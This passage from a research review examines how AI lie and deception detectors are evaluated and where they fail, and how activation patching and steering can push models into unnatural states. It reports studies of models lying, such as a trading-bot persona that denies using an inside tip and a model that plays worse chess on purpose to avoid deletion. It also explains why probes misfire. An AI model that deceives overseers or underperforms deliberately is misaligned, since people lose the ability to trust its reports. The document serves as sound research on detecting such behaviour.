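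A bias like this can distort a probe's results in two ways. If the lies come from the trained model and the truths from the original, a vector that is always present in the trained model separates the two groups perfectly, even if it represents something unrelated to lying, such as cakes. If both come from the trained model, the bias shifts every score equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged but can cause errors when the threshold was set on another model.

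Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to whatever all their training examples have in common. In three models they tested, removing the bias worsened predictions on the training data, and in two of the three it improved predictions on ordinary web text. Mixing in just one web sample for every ten training examples reduced the bias substantially, but in Llama 3.2 1B it also weakened the false beliefs that the researchers wanted to instil. Ordinary chat training produced little or no such bias, so this is mainly a problem for specially built models.

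### What the usual checks can miss

Control labels test whether a probe is flexible enough to learn almost anything. For instance, a researcher can give each topic an arbitrary label and train a probe to predict it. If the probe succeeds on new statements about the same topics, it can memorise topics, and a high score for lying may come from the same ability. But the probe in the worked example would pass this check, because arbitrary labels are unrelated to surprise. It would also help to label the same text by surprise and check whether the lie probe's scores predict those labels.

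Researchers can also choose lies and truths that were equally surprising to the model, which in the worked example leaves lying as the only difference. Such pairs are hard to find when the model reliably gives the right answer, as it does for Australia's capital. A lie that is as likely as the truth will often come from a question the model can't answer, so the probe may detect ignorance instead of lying. One alternative is to include the same answers after a prompt that tells the model to lie, which makes the truth the surprising answer. Even then, equal average surprise can hide differences between individual tokens, and the text may still conflict with what the model had planned to write.

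A text-only baseline is a simple classifier that is given the words but not the activations. In *False Sense of Security*, classifiers that counted words and short phrases were usually over 95% accurate, not far behind the probes. This suggests that the probes may also rely on wording, but doesn't prove it, because two classifiers can get the same score in different ways. Low baseline accuracy doesn't rule out a biased probe either. Suppose that "Sydney" and "Canberra" each appear equally often as the answer to a question about Australia's capital and one about its largest city. Each name is true half the time, so a classifier that adds up evidence from single words can do no better than chance. The model would still assign lower probability to the false answers, and a probe could use that difference alone to separate them from the true ones.

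Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, which can show when a direction's meaning changes between them. This works only if the datasets don't share a flaw. Devbunova notes that earlier probes for evaluation awareness generalised to new datasets, but that those datasets rarely separated evaluation from benchmark format. Similarly, a probe that mostly measures surprise could seem to detect lying in five different collections of forced lies.

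The result also depends on whether the researcher refits the probe for each new condition. Jayabahu compared 14 system prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, as if some prompts had reversed the representation of truth. A single probe fitted on another prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For the prompt with the largest gap, both probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the disagreement. Refitting made sense for Haller and colleagues, who wanted to know what the activations still contained. To find out whether a lie detector will work in practice, a researcher has to fix the probe and its threshold in advance, then test them on lies that a model wrote itself.

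## Deception detectors as a test case

Even when a model writes its own false statement, the words alone don't show whether it is lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may be lying, mistaken or speaking for a character. If a researcher wrote the answer, as in the earlier examples, the model hasn't chosen to assert anything.

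*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. A lie alone does not meet this definition. To label a response as deceptive, a researcher therefore needs evidence about what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

A more modest aim is to detect known falsehoods, meaning statements that contradict the model's beliefs, whatever its intentions. Smith and colleagues note that such a detector might also respond when a researcher forces a model to say something it doesn't believe. Forced text could then be a legitimate source of positive examples. But the detector might also respond to fiction, and it would miss a model that misleads people without saying anything false.

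Testing any lie detector also involves a circularity. To show that a model believed the opposite of what it said, the researcher needs a way to find out what it believed, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that this limits test sets to lies that researchers can detect in at least one setting.

### Forced training text and free test responses

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes on two datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-play scenarios.

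Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the first kind of probe. A system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive, and the model's turn then contains a statement from an existing collection of facts, with the last five words removed. For example, "The city of Canberra is the capital of the country of Australia" would become "The city of Canberra is the capital". The probe is trained on the activations at the last five tokens of the shortened statement.

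All of this text is forced, but the design avoids the problem with writing "Sydney" after a plain question. The words are the same under both instructions, and the statement stops before it becomes clear whether it is true. The instruction to deceive also makes a false ending more likely, so the model might be preparing to lie when its activations are recorded. But the model never actually lies, so the probe may detect an intention to deceive or just the presence of the instruction.

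The tests used deceptive responses that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had produced itself. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately performs badly on some tasks. A response's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of unrelated chat responses, the probe flagged 95–99% of the deceptive ones. This is some of the best evidence for forcing, because a probe trained on short, forced statements worked on longer responses that the model wrote freely.

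The detection rates are less reliable than the AUROCs. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the rates only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The published method averages the scores within each chat response, then sets the threshold so that 1% of responses exceed it. The code pools the scores of all tokens and takes their 99th percentile, which gives long responses more weight. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of deceptive responses caught on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must be higher, so the original one flagged more than 1% of chat responses. The correction doesn't affect AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

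Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also caution that the probe may respond to text about deception rather than to deception itself. Unrelated chat is a weak test of this because it seldom mentions deceiving anyone. Honest responses to the same scenarios are a better test, but their content also differs from that of deceptive responses, since an honest trader admits using the tip and a dishonest one denies it.

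### A probe that may detect denials

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked more closely at what such a probe learns. They trained probes for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on role-play responses from the same project and tested them on three of the project's other datasets. They don't state which model wrote the responses, so another model may have written the lies that the smaller model processed.

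The probe had an AUROC of 0.874 when the trader had already hidden its use of the tip and the manager asked it to confirm its story. It scored 0.706 on the trader's first report and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on the test datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information needed to separate honest from deceptive responses, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that transferred poorly.

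To find a better one, Yoo and Skapars used principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Starting from none of the top 100 components of the role-play activations, they repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. They still fitted the probe's weights only to role-play data. On examples held out from the selection, AUROC rose to roughly 0.93 for the trader's first report, with about 15 components, and to roughly 0.83 for underperformance, with about 14.

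This shows that a better set of components exists, but a researcher would need labelled lies of the new kind to find it this way. Yoo and Skapars therefore also tried a method that used only the role-play data. They showed GPT-5-mini the examples that activated each component most and least, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how useful it would be for detecting other kinds of deception. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the trader's first report. The share of the possible improvement this achieved was

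$$\frac{0.881-0.706}{0.929-0.706}\approx 0.78$$

On underperformance, the AUROC rose only to 0.662, or 25% of the possible improvement.

According to GPT-5-mini's descriptions, some of the components the original probe relied on most were about explicit "Yes" and "No" answers, while those that transferred were about more abstract distinctions, such as denying or deflecting versus giving specific details. But a direction for denial could do well on the insider-trading tests even if it had little to do with lying, because the liars in those tests deny using the tip. GPT-5-mini's output included the caveat that truthful speakers also deny things. A useful control would be a trader who never received a tip and truthfully says so.

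The experiment covered one layer of one model, and Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether the components affect the model's behaviour.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

These scores also depend on which responses count as deceptive. Yoo and Skapars used four datasets in which GPT-4o marked 766 of 1,995 responses (38%) as ambiguous. They removed those responses, so the results apply only to the ones that GPT-4o did not mark as ambiguous.

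Smith and colleagues argue that even cases that seem clear may be mislabeled. Chughtai, one of Smith's coauthors, had also helped build the 2025 probes.

One of their concerns is that false answers can be reflexes. Suppose researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model has probably learned a response to the name, as an opossum plays dead when threatened, and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, acts on a belief about how an opponent will react, and would do something else if that belief changed. Researchers usually can't distinguish these cases from one transcript. They have to vary the situation, for example by changing what the model knows about its listener, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common internally, so a detector that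 works on one may not work on the other.

The model may also treat a scenario as fiction. The insider-trading prompt, for example, gives it a detailed persona as a trading bot called Alpha. Smith and colleagues found signs of role-play in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, cast as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, described its rigid posture and steady gaze before assuring the president that all was well. When asked directly, most of the models they tested judged most groups of MASK prompts less plausible than system prompts from real applications. However, the question itself may have prompted this judgment, so the result doesn't show that the models treated the scenarios as implausible while answering.

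A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept to this identity even after they told it that it could stop role-playing. The same message almost always made Gemini drop a MASK persona, and it also made Gemini drop the Qwen identity when the prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" contradicts what the model says elsewhere but isn't a lie. Gemini may instead have just been following its system prompt, since an instruction to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend but doesn't clearly cancel "You are Qwen". Either way, a contradiction between two contexts doesn't prove that the model lied in one of them.

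These objections apply no matter who wrote the text, so letting the model write freely doesn't answer them. Written reasoning can help, because a model that explicitly plans to deceive someone is usually easy to label. But if every positive example contains such a plan, a detector can succeed by recognising discussion of deception, the weakness Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned about.

The objections also don't show that existing probes fail on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might generalise, but argue that researchers lack clear enough examples of strategic deception to test whether it does. How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues point out that a detector can be useful in an audit if it responds to something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. It would need to be much more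 reliable to support a claim that a model has no hidden goal.

### Liars' Bench and models trained to lie

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) avoided the question of intent in *Liars' Bench*, a collection of tests for lie detectors. They count a response as a lie if the model believes it to be false. The tests vary in what the lie is about and why the model tells it. In one, a user asks a question about hazardous science and adds that the right answer will help them build a biological weapon. If the model normally answers correctly but answers incorrectly here, the researchers label the answer a lie. Other tests use models trained to behave deceptively, such as one that assumes the user is of a particular gender but denies knowing it when asked.

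In many of the settings, two kinds of detector had balanced accuracy close to 50%, which is chance level. One was an activation probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The other used the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated yes/no questions, asked after its response, to predict whether it had lied.

Some of these failures may not be the detectors' fault. Cooney and colleagues used a model without safety refusals to check the hazardous-science test's answer key on responses from Llama-3.3-70B. It disagreed with the key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies, but only 13% of those labelled honest. Where the key is wrong, Llama may have answered correctly and been labelled as lying. In an earlier version of the test, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt their plan, which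 is hardly an attempt to deceive.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models whose hidden beliefs are visible in their reasoning. For instance, one model reasons that the user is female and uses feminine word forms when translating into French, but claims not to know the user's gender. These models seemed to hold their beliefs more firmly than earlier ones, because they also applied these beliefs to tasks not covered in training. But the written reasoning may not reflect the model's computation, so the labels remain uncertain.

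The researchers trained a separate probe for each model, following the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The probes' median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on the original models prompted to lie about trivia and 0.52 on the models trained to lie. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a poorly placed threshold. If the probes flagged 1% of honest answers, as they did on the chats used to set the threshold, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that they caught only about 5% of the lies.

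Fine-tuning may not be the main cause of the probe's poor performance. For the gender secret, Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary model a system prompt describing the same behaviour. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50 and its AUROC was 0.68. It had learned from forced statements about the world, and it seems to have struggled with this kind of lie whether the researchers produced it by fine-tuning or by prompting.

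### Training on lies that models wrote

If forced training text were the main problem, detectors trained on freely written lies should generalise better. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, set out to test this. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models, in 12 settings designed to make models lie. The procedure had four main steps:

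1. Ask the model a question in a neutral context and record its answer as its belief.
2. Ask again under pressure, for example through a threat or an assigned role.
3. Check whether the new answer contradicts the recorded belief, and whether the model keeps to it when challenged.
4. Give the conversation and the correct answer to GPT-5, which removes doubtful cases.

In one setting, the researchers tell the model that it will be shut down and its weights deleted if its chess rating exceeds 1,200. The model then chooses the worse of two moves and stands by it when asked to reconsider. In another, worked examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. The researchers then put the star on a wrong answer, and the model picks that answer and gives a plausible explanation that never mentions the star. In other settings, the researchers test whether models agree with a user's mistaken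 opinion or deny having abilities they have shown elsewhere.

The GPT-5 review changed about 25% of the labels. The original labels for agreement with users were especially poor because the researchers had counted every change towards the user's opinion as a lie, even though a hint sometimes changes a model's answer at random. GPT-5's agreement with a human annotator ranged from 60% to 100% across seven categories, with only five to ten examples in each.

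Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to read a conversation and say whether they had lied in it. They trained on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples per group and equal numbers of lies and truths, and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new ones, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. Combining more datasets didn't help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

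The detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. Training on conversations where a model claimed it couldn't produce text art helped detect deliberately bad chess, perhaps because the model claims an inability in both. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. This suggests that the detectors learned the form of each setting rather than a general concept of lying.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. The labels may include reflexive answers, or answers from models whose beliefs had changed with the context, as Smith and colleagues had warned. Or a model may be unable to tell why it gave an answer. In the star example, it might choose the starred option through one process and explain the choice through another that has no information about the star, in which case training couldn't teach it to report the star's influence.

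Asking the model in the third person whether an AI had lied gave better results than asking about its own lies, which fits this last explanation. But the comparison is confounded, because the basic third-person prompt let the model write out its reasons, while the basic self-report prompt allowed only a one-letter answer.

The study shows that training on a model's own lies isn't enough to produce a general detector. It doesn't show how much the source of the text matters, because it had no matching detector trained only on forced lies. The detectors also differed greatly from activation probes, since fine-tuning changed the model's weights and the model had to answer a question about itself. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged and might use information that the model can't report.

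How the researchers presented the conversations may matter too. In the self-report format, they pasted each conversation in as plain text with speaker labels, so the model read its earlier answer as part of a document rather than in its own turn. This changed the tokens around the answer, so the activations must have changed too. Even detectors trained on freely written lies may therefore not have had access to the model's state when it wrote them.

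### Matching the text or including the choice

Other evidence for the benefit of on-policy text is also modest. In the activation oracle experiments mentioned earlier, *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that replacing the question-and-answer dataset produced more than twice the gain of replacing web text with the model's own reasoning. The researchers designed the new questions about the later part of a model's reasoning to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone. The new dataset also used on-policy reasoning, so the larger gain may come partly from the source of the text and partly from better questions. These experiments don't measure lie detection directly, but they suggest that using on-policy text may matter less than choosing examples that can't be solved by reading the words.

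Forced pairs rule out the wording of the answer as an explanation. But the model didn't choose the answer, so a researcher can't know whether its activations resemble those before a real lie.

A freely generated lie captures any choice the model makes to lie, but also the circumstances that led to it. In the chess example from Hopkins and colleagues, the prompt for the lie contains a threat of deletion, while the prompt for the honest answer doesn't. In one of their factual examples, the honest answer is the single word "Yes", and the lie is a paragraph written in the style of public relations. A detector trained on such pairs could separate the lies from the honest answers by the threat or the length.

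Researchers can remove some of these differences without forcing the answer. For their test of prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues asked each trivia question twice, once with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a system prompt that encouraged lying. They drew the prompts at random from 64 of each kind, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. Both answers therefore have the same topic, and no single phrase in the prompts identifies the lies. But the prompts still differ in whether they encourage lying, and a model that lies on request may only be role-playing.

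The same study allows a rough comparison between forced and free training data. Besides the probe trained on forced statements, Cooney and colleagues trained one on the models' own answers. They told each model to lie or be honest about which country a city is in, then asked "Did you lie in the last message?" and used the activations at the model's yes or no to train the probe. On prompted lies across about 30 models, the two probes had almost the same median balanced accuracy, 0.84 for the one trained on forced text and 0.82 for the one trained on free text.

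On the models trained to lie, the probe built from free answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, against 0.52 for the probe built from forced text. Both had an AUROC of 0.75, so they ranked lies above honest answers equally well, and the difference in accuracy came from where their thresholds fell. The probes also differed in their training questions and in the token they read, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forcing. But it gives little reason to think that replacing forced text with free text would by itself solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar lies.

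## When the experimenter changes the activations directly

Forced text may be unlike anything a model would write, but the model still computes its activations from that text. But patching and steering can put the model in a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent representations and ask when they undermine an experiment's conclusion.

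Nearly every altered activation differs at least slightly from any that a text would produce, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length and each produces one exact set of numbers. The important questions are how far the altered activation lies from natural ones and whether the later layers process it the same way.

### Zeros, averages, noise and swaps

A typical patching experiment has three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes the input so that the model no longer answers "Paris". In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted input again, but the researcher restores one of the saved activations. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that activation was enough to bring back the answer. Researchers also patch in the other direction, from corrupted to clean,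 to find out which activations are necessary for the answer. The two directions can give different results. If an answer depends on two components together, restoring only one won't bring the answer back, but corrupting either one is enough to lose it.

There are four common ways to remove or corrupt information:

- Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. But zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a number normally lies between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 is a large disturbance, not a neutral removal.
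- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset. The average is usually closer to natural values, but it may never occur itself. A number that is always 3 or −3 can have an average of 0.
- Gaussian noise changes the input vectors of the key words, here "Eiffel Tower", by adding random numbers to them. The resulting vectors do not belong to any word.
- A swap replaces the key words with similar ones, as in "The Colosseum is in". The model processes ordinary text in both the clean and the corrupted run, and only the patched run mixes the two.

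*reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, makes the same distinction: *reward-lens* (2026) labels zero ablation out-of-distribution by construction.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared swaps with noise and is the main source of the advice to prefer swaps. In GPT-2 XL, an older open model, noise made the layers around layer 16 look especially important for recalling facts. This peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps, where it was barely visible. A researcher using noise would therefore have been much more confident about where the facts were located than one using swaps.

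Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in a smaller model, GPT-2 small, which can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Several of its attention heads (parallel units that each carry out part of self-attention) copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads switched to "John" but otherwise behaved as before. When the researchers instead added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

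Divided attention might be a sensible response to not knowing which name was repeated. A second result, which is harder to explain that way, involves another group of heads that signals which name the copying heads should avoid. Restoring this group's clean output brought the answer back completely after a swap (1.04, where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 the clean run) but only about halfway after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently disturbed something else as well. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are wrong. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swaps gave sharper peaks than noise did.

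*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also recommends swaps, but mainly because they are precise, and only secondarily because they keep activations closer to natural ones. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of a model that deal with the landmark, while patching between an English sentence and its Italian translation finds the parts that deal with language. Neither pair reveals parts that process both of its sentences in the same way, so the paper suggests trying several corrupted prompts.

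Even a well-chosen swap can mislead, because models sometimes have backup heads, which do little until another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup heads replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the measured effect was less than a third of the original head's actual contribution.

The other problem is that the measurement can make damage look like recovery. Researchers often use the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Suppose that in the corrupted run the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.90 and "Paris" 0.01, so the logit difference is log(0.01/0.90), or −4.5. A patch that only damages the model might lower "Rome" to 0.05 and leave "Paris" at 0.01. The logit difference then rises to −1.6, as if the patch had partly restored "Paris", although "Paris" is no more likely than before. Researchers can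 catch this mistake by looking at each probability separately.

### Two natural points can make an unnatural one

A swap keeps the text natural, but the patched activation may still not be. Grant and colleagues show this with a circle. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ both lie on its edge. If a researcher takes the first number from one point and the second from the other, the result is $(r,r)$, whose distance from the centre is

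$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=\sqrt{2}\,r\approx1.41\,r$$

The new point is outside the disc, even though both of its numbers came from natural activations. Grant and colleagues prove that boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex shapes where exchanging coordinates never produces a point outside the shape. Replacing the whole vector avoids the problem at that position, but later layers still combine the replacement with activations from the other text.

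The proof shows that such points exist, not that experiments often produce them. Grant and colleagues therefore measured three methods in language models:

- In mean-difference patching, the researcher adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features. The researchers replaced each activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.
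- Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activation space that gathers one variable, such as the position of a name, into a few coordinates. The researcher then swaps those coordinates between runs. The search keeps the rotation for which these swaps best produce the intended answers.

Grant and colleagues compared the altered and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Two samples of natural activations also differ, so the baseline was the distance between two such samples. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural activations exceeded this baseline. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. It does show that reaching the intended answer, which the methods often do, isn't evidence that the model was in a natural state.

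### When a departure does harm

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless when it lies in directions that don't affect the later computation. For example, if the next step only adds two numbers together, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other moves the activation a long way but leaves the sum the same. Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. This one would be harmless for a claim about the sum but harmful for a claim about how much each number contributes to it.

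A harmful divergence activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct an example with four input numbers and three units. Each unit applies the function ReLU, which turns negative values into 0 and leaves positive ones alone:

$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)$$

$$u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5)$$

$$u_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

The network adds up the three units and assigns an input to class A if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural activations, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. The mean-difference vector from B to A is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the two class-B activations gives the last two rows below.

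| Activation | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

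The patch moves both cases into class A, so the experiment is a complete success if judged by its answers. Case 1 reaches class A only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations, while case 2 reaches it through unit 1, as one of the natural class-A activations does. Both patched activations are 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so distance does not distinguish the cases either.

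Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations and testing it again. In case 1 this turns unit 3 off and the activation no longer counts as class A, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from the divergence. But the same correction also removes the effect in case 2. Both patched activations have the same nearest mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is the average of class A. Its total is 0, and the network does not place it in class A. So an effect can disappear after this correction even if it did not use a hidden pathway.

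Checking which units are active identifies the problem here. This would be harder in a language model, where a researcher can only check that a unit was inactive on the sampled texts. GPT-2 also uses a smoother activation function than ReLU, so its units have no exact "off" state.

A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network to three classes, with totals

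$$A=u_1+u_2+0.5u_3,\qquad B=0.25,\qquad C=u_3+c-1$$

where $c$ is a number from the context, and ties go to the earlier class. For the patched case 1, $u_3$ is 0.5, so A and B both equal 0.25 and C equals $c-0.5$. With $c=0$, the network answers A, as intended. With $c=1$, C rises to 0.5 and wins. On natural activations $u_3$ is 0, so C would only reach 0 in the same context and could not win. A researcher who tested only the first context would have missed this side effect.

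### A direction that borrows its effect

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described a hidden pathway that can arise when researchers patch a single direction, before Grant and colleagues wrote about hidden pathways in general. In its simplest example, a model takes a number $x$, computes the hidden activation $(x,0,x)$ and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The output ignores the first hidden number, $h_1$, and gets its value from the third, $h_3$. The second number, $h_2$, is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 on real inputs but would change the output if it were not.

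To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher changes only the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+\bigl(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h\bigr)\,v$$

Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches from a run with input 5, using the direction halfway between the first two hidden numbers. The hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. The patch achieves this even though it leaves the third hidden number, which carries the signal, unchanged. It uses the difference in the first hidden number, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which does affect the output but never differs between inputs.

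Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task with the two names. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the position of the names at two places around layer 8, the hidden activation of the MLP (the step in each layer that transforms every vector separately) and the residual stream (the main vector that passes from layer to layer). They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of 100% means the model no longer favours either name, and a larger reduction means it favours the wrong name.

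| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP's output depends on at most a quarter of the dimensions of its hidden activation. When the researchers removed the part of the MLP direction that has no effect on the output by itself, most of the direction's effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Patching the whole MLP activation, which includes the direction, slightly helped the model give the right name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching along the MLP direction created a signal instead of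 revealing one the model uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because natural activations vary in many directions that the next step ignores, so even a direction that carries a real signal can have a large ignored part. They point to the third hidden number in the simple example, which carries the signal by design. When they remove the ignored part of its direction, only 20% of the effect remains and patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer.

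The 20% depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled. Wu and colleagues left it at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the whole line it lies on, which means rescaling it to length 1. The reply states that rescaling would make the problem worse, but putting the rescaled direction into the formula above gives a hidden activation of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, the full effect. The misleading direction also gets the full effect, because the output is a single number and removing the ignored part leaves the same line in both cases. The simple example can't show whether either version of the test works.

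Wu and colleagues call the remaining evidence, from GPT-2, weak. The MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers in a model that solves 91.6% of these problems, while their own searches in other models often have success rates of about 85%. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that flipped answers are the wrong measure, because several components usually contribute to an answer. A component that removes half the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

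The two groups disagree less about the mechanism than about what to call it. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent structure. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both their reply and the version that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to control the output, since the patch does that either way. A pathway that ordinary text never activates is a real property of the network, but it doesn't explain how the model works on ordinary text. Grant and colleagues note that any movement along a dormant direction is by definition a divergence, because natural activations do not vary along it.

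### Keeping patched activations close to natural ones

Distributed alignment search normally judges a rotation only by the model's answers, so it has no reason to avoid unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for them, the counterfactual latent loss. After a successful swap, the researcher knows which values the variables should have, for example "the repeated name comes first" together with the original names. The researcher collects natural activations with exactly those values and averages them to get a target $h_{CL}$. The loss compares the patched activation $\hat h$ with this target:

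$$L_{CL}=\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{CL}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{CL})$$

The first term of the loss penalises distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training adjusts the rotation but not the model's weights. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, adding a small amount of this loss brought the patched activations closer to natural ones, and the swaps produced the intended answers as often as before.

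The researchers also tested a version of the loss that uses only the coordinates holding the variables. They built artificial activations for ten classes, with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, and trained a small network to classify them. The earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions was 0.032 when they trained the rotation on answers alone and 0.007 when they trained it with the new loss alone. Swaps produced the intended answer over 99% of the time in both cases.

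Rotations also seemed to transfer better when the activations were closer during training. The researchers trained rotations on a group of classes that lay close together and tested them on a group that lay further apart, and vice versa. Rotations trained with the new loss did better. Across 30 training runs, how close the activations were during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the other group. But those runs mixed three training objectives, so part of this relationship may reflect differences between the objectives. All the evidence on transfer comes from artificial data.

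Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not rule out a hidden pathway. The target is an average, and in the ReLU example the average of class A was not itself in class A. The method also needs natural examples labelled with the right values, which a researcher may not have for a property like deception.

There is also no general test for harm. Grant and colleagues propose one for cases where "harmless" means having no effect on the later computation. The test estimates the natural range from the patched activation's nearest neighbours, isolates the part of the activation outside that range, and adds that part to many natural activations to see whether the output changes. They warn that the test is approximate and can miss effects that appear only in some contexts.

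### Steering results differ between models

Steering carries an extra risk because the researcher chooses how strongly to change the activations. Grant and colleagues mention published experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Models also differ a good deal in which strength works, and in whether any does.

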